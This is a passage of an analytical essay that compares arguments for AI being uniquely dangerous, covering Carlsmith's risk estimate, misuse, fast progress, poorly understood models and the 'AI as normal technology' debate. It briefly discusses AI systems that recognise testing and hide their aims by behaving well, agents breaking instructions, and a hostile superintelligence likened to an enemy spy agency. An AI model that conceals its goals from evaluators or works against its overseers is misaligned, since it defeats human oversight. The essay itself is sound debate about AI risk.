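Critics say Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too small. Someone reluctant to give any premise more than 80% can't reach a total above 26% with six premises, but can reach 51% with three. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of six. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that the framing may bias people towards low numbers. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a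 catastrophe to occur. If he asked instead what would have to happen for humanity to become safe, people who were unsure about every step would find safety improbable.

Both framings are legitimate and should lead a careful person to the same answer. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones. His calculation is therefore a poor way to settle on a number, but it helps people find which premise they disagree about. It leaves out misuse, which needs a separate argument.

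### AI as a means to other dangerous technologies

Some technologies that nobody has built yet might be able to destroy humanity. If AI helps people develop them sooner and makes them available to more people, it could lead to catastrophe even if it has no goals of its own.

AI Impacts lists two objections. Building a catastrophic technology doesn't make it likely that anyone will use it, and weapons that could cause extinction may be out of reach for a long time, even with advanced AI. The first is a good objection when only a few governments have the technology, since they usually have a lot to lose. It becomes weaker as more people gain access. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 10,000 people have the ability, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would release it. If 10 million people have the ability, about ten of them would,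 so a release is much more likely.

The second objection is still reasonable. AI systems have become very good at hacking, but they gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory, and a virus that could kill everyone is much harder to make than one that could start an epidemic.

AI can help people make dangerous things, as can scientific education, the internet and cheap DNA synthesis. This is a reason to think AI is dangerous, but hardly a reason to think it is uniquely dangerous. AI may help in more fields at once, though that is mostly a difference of degree.

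A stronger argument is that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that inspectors could control nuclear weapons to some extent because building one requires enriched uranium. They argued that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading systems within months. They therefore oppose strict controls and want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Someone more worried could accept the same facts and conclude that the danger is greater because nobody can contain it. Either way, AI shares this lack of a bottleneck with most software and much of biology.

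### Events too fast to steer

People need time to notice a problem, discuss it and agree on a response. If AI makes technology and society change much faster, the time to make important decisions could pass before anyone has made a deliberate choice.

The best objection is that human decisions can get faster too. AI could help officials read reports, test policies and negotiate agreements more quickly. People can also slow events down. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. These gave people back some control, even though traders' computers were still far faster than any human.

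AI development would be harder to pause than trading on a stock exchange, because an exchange can stop everyone at once, whereas an AI company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. Faster progress also makes a lead more valuable. If AI's abilities double every year, a company six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they double every three months, the same lead makes its systems four times as capable. Carlsmith mentions this effect and adds that rapid improvement gives people less experience of small failures before they face large ones.

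Earlier technologies have also changed society faster than governments could respond, so speed alone doesn't set AI apart. AI may differ in that it can do some of the research that improves it. Grace points out that technology has always helped people to improve technology, and that a feedback loop can be slow. AI already contributes to faster progress in at least one company, but nobody has shown that the process will keep accelerating. If it does, this argument supports the view that AI is especially dangerous; otherwise, AI will be another fast-moving technology that needs better regulation.

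This is also the argument that fast progress supports most directly, since the speed is itself the danger.

### Powerful systems that nobody understands

Developers train AI models instead of designing each part, so they don't fully understand how the models work. This makes the models more likely to do something unexpected, and if they are powerful, the consequences could be serious.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of a tool made by Epic, an American software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was an excellent clue in the test data, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, but it was no help in warning a doctor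 who hadn't yet noticed the sepsis.

That failure endangered patients, but it couldn't have threatened humanity. The argument doesn't explain how an accident would grow into an existential catastrophe, and AI Impacts gives this as one of its counterarguments.

People have often used things they didn't understand. Farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Doctors recommended aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone explained how it relieved pain. Doctors learned from experience what it did, at what dose, and to whom.

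Experience is a less reliable guide to AI than to a drug like aspirin, because an AI system may be able to tell when it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) says the case for catastrophe depends partly on the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could hide its aims by behaving well in tests, but only if it had aims to hide, so the most distinctive part of the problem is part of the argument about agents. Our lack of understanding of AI systems makes bad goals harder to find, but by itself it is evidence only that AI is dangerous, not that it is uniquely dangerous.

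Surprise matters more to this argument than to most of the others, because an ability that developers didn't predict is direct evidence that they don't understand what they built.

### The other six arguments

The weakest argument is that AI will change a great deal and large changes tend to bring large risks. Without an account of how those changes would lead to catastrophe, this doesn't support the claim that AI is dangerous, let alone more dangerous than other technologies. The world's electricity supply also has enormous effects, but nobody regards power companies as an existential risk for that reason.

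Two other arguments are good reasons to worry about power in general. AI might help one group impose a future that most other people would find terrible, but so could anything that gives people more power, including wealth. AI might also push companies or countries into competition that harms all of them, as nuclear weapons did, but it might equally help them cooperate. For example, one reader suggested that an AI inspector could check whether a country was keeping to a treaty without revealing its military secrets, which human inspectors can't promise.

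Another argument is that people will let AI make their decisions because it decides better, and will then lose control of the future. People already rely on software and large companies that are more competent than they are, usually without becoming powerless, because they can switch to a competitor. They would lose control to AI only if they could no longer take the decisions back. That could happen gradually if people forgot how to do the work, so the argument gives a reason to think AI is dangerous even if every system behaves well.

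The comparison with other species does single out AI. Humans dominate chimpanzees because of superior abilities, so an AI with abilities superior to ours might dominate us. But Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. He also points out that we can influence how AI systems turn out, while chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about creating anything smarter than ourselves, but it gives little idea of how likely a disaster is.

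The argument from expert opinion isn't based on any feature of AI. Expert opinion can support the claim that AI is dangerous only to the extent that the experts have good reasons for it.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of the arguments that AI is more dangerous than other technologies. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people remained in charge. In their view, after someone invents a better AI method, somebody has to build products with it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which can take decades. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it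 accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They expect this slow spread to give people time to adapt, and supervising AI to become a growing part of many jobs. They also think the idea of superintelligence is confused. They argue that power is what matters, and that technology has so far increased the power of humans.

The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mostly at the most careful ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. More importantly, an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for factories or hospitals to change. If self-improvement inside a few companies produced vastly more capable AI, the slow spread of earlier AI through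 the economy would offer little protection.

The two sides also disagree about how to control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, monitoring and layered security like that used against fraudulent emails. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures help while AI is roughly as capable as people, but it compares a hostile superintelligence to a foreign intelligence agency. An organisation can keep out ordinary criminals with good passwords, but if it faces enemy spies it must also make sure that its own staff aren't working for them. The comparison is apt if such an AI is coming, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is.

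By 2026 it had become clearer that "normal" can mean two things. In May, Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his view, he agrees with them that AI is affecting jobs slowly but thinks that risks unknown even to its developers make it abnormal. They answered that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow adoption. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool, so the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

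A technology can spread slowly through the economy and still be extremely dangerous, so the economic figures don't show that AI is safe. In the 1950s, nuclear power produced hardly any of the world's electricity, while the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons.

Some of the dispute is about motives. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. They probably do, but that isn't evidence that it's false. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* more fairly observes that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

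Predictions are a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The 2026 finding that AI raised donations far more effectively than professional canvassers is some evidence against the persuasion prediction. It isn't decisive, because people who give money to a cause they believe in may not be acting against their own interests.

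### When "AI is different" becomes an excuse

Sceptics also make the more general objection that no historical record can count against some arguments for AI risk, because those arguments concern a kind of system nobody has ever observed. If someone points out that no earlier technology has destroyed humanity, a person who believes in the risk can answer that AI is different. If someone mentions a practical obstacle, that person can answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it. The sceptics add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even though they have archives to study, so it should be much harder to predict how an unprecedented machine would behave.

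Narayanan and Kapoor make a related complaint. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero and further research might reveal this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They say estimates of AI catastrophe are based on neither a validated model nor a set of similar past events.

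The AI Futures Project replies that other accepted risks would fail the same test. Forecasters on Metaculus disagree widely about nuclear war. A quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also recalls early March 2020, when some people correctly expected the new coronavirus to keep spreading exponentially, while others trusted the general rule that very bad outcomes are rare. This is a single example chosen with hindsight, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions a counterexample, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

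The past is also less informative than it seems, because the answer depends on what we compare AI with. Suppose history contains 24 technologies as far-reaching as electricity, and none caused an existential catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, is:

probability = 1 / (number of past cases + 2)

The estimate is about 4% if we compare AI with the 24 cases and about 0.1% if we compare it with 1,000 notable inventions, even though nothing about AI has changed. Neither group includes a technology that could do the research to improve itself, or one that pursued aims its users had forbidden. If either feature makes AI dangerous, there are no past cases to count.

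People sometimes have to judge a technology's dangers from how it works because it has no safety record. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they had no earlier reactor failures to study. They worked out how the reaction could run out of control and installed rods to stop it. Their reasoning also drew on measurements they had made of how neutrons behaved in uranium.

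The sceptics' objection is therefore strong against the claim that a superintelligence could overcome any defence, since nobody can measure that. It is weaker against the claims that agents act against instructions and that AI speeds up its own development, because researchers can test both on existing systems. The argument about the wrong goals would be much weaker if better training stopped more capable agents from breaking the rules, even when the agents had no reason to think anyone was watching. The argument about speed would also be much weaker if AI's contribution to research stopped growing as the remaining problems became harder.
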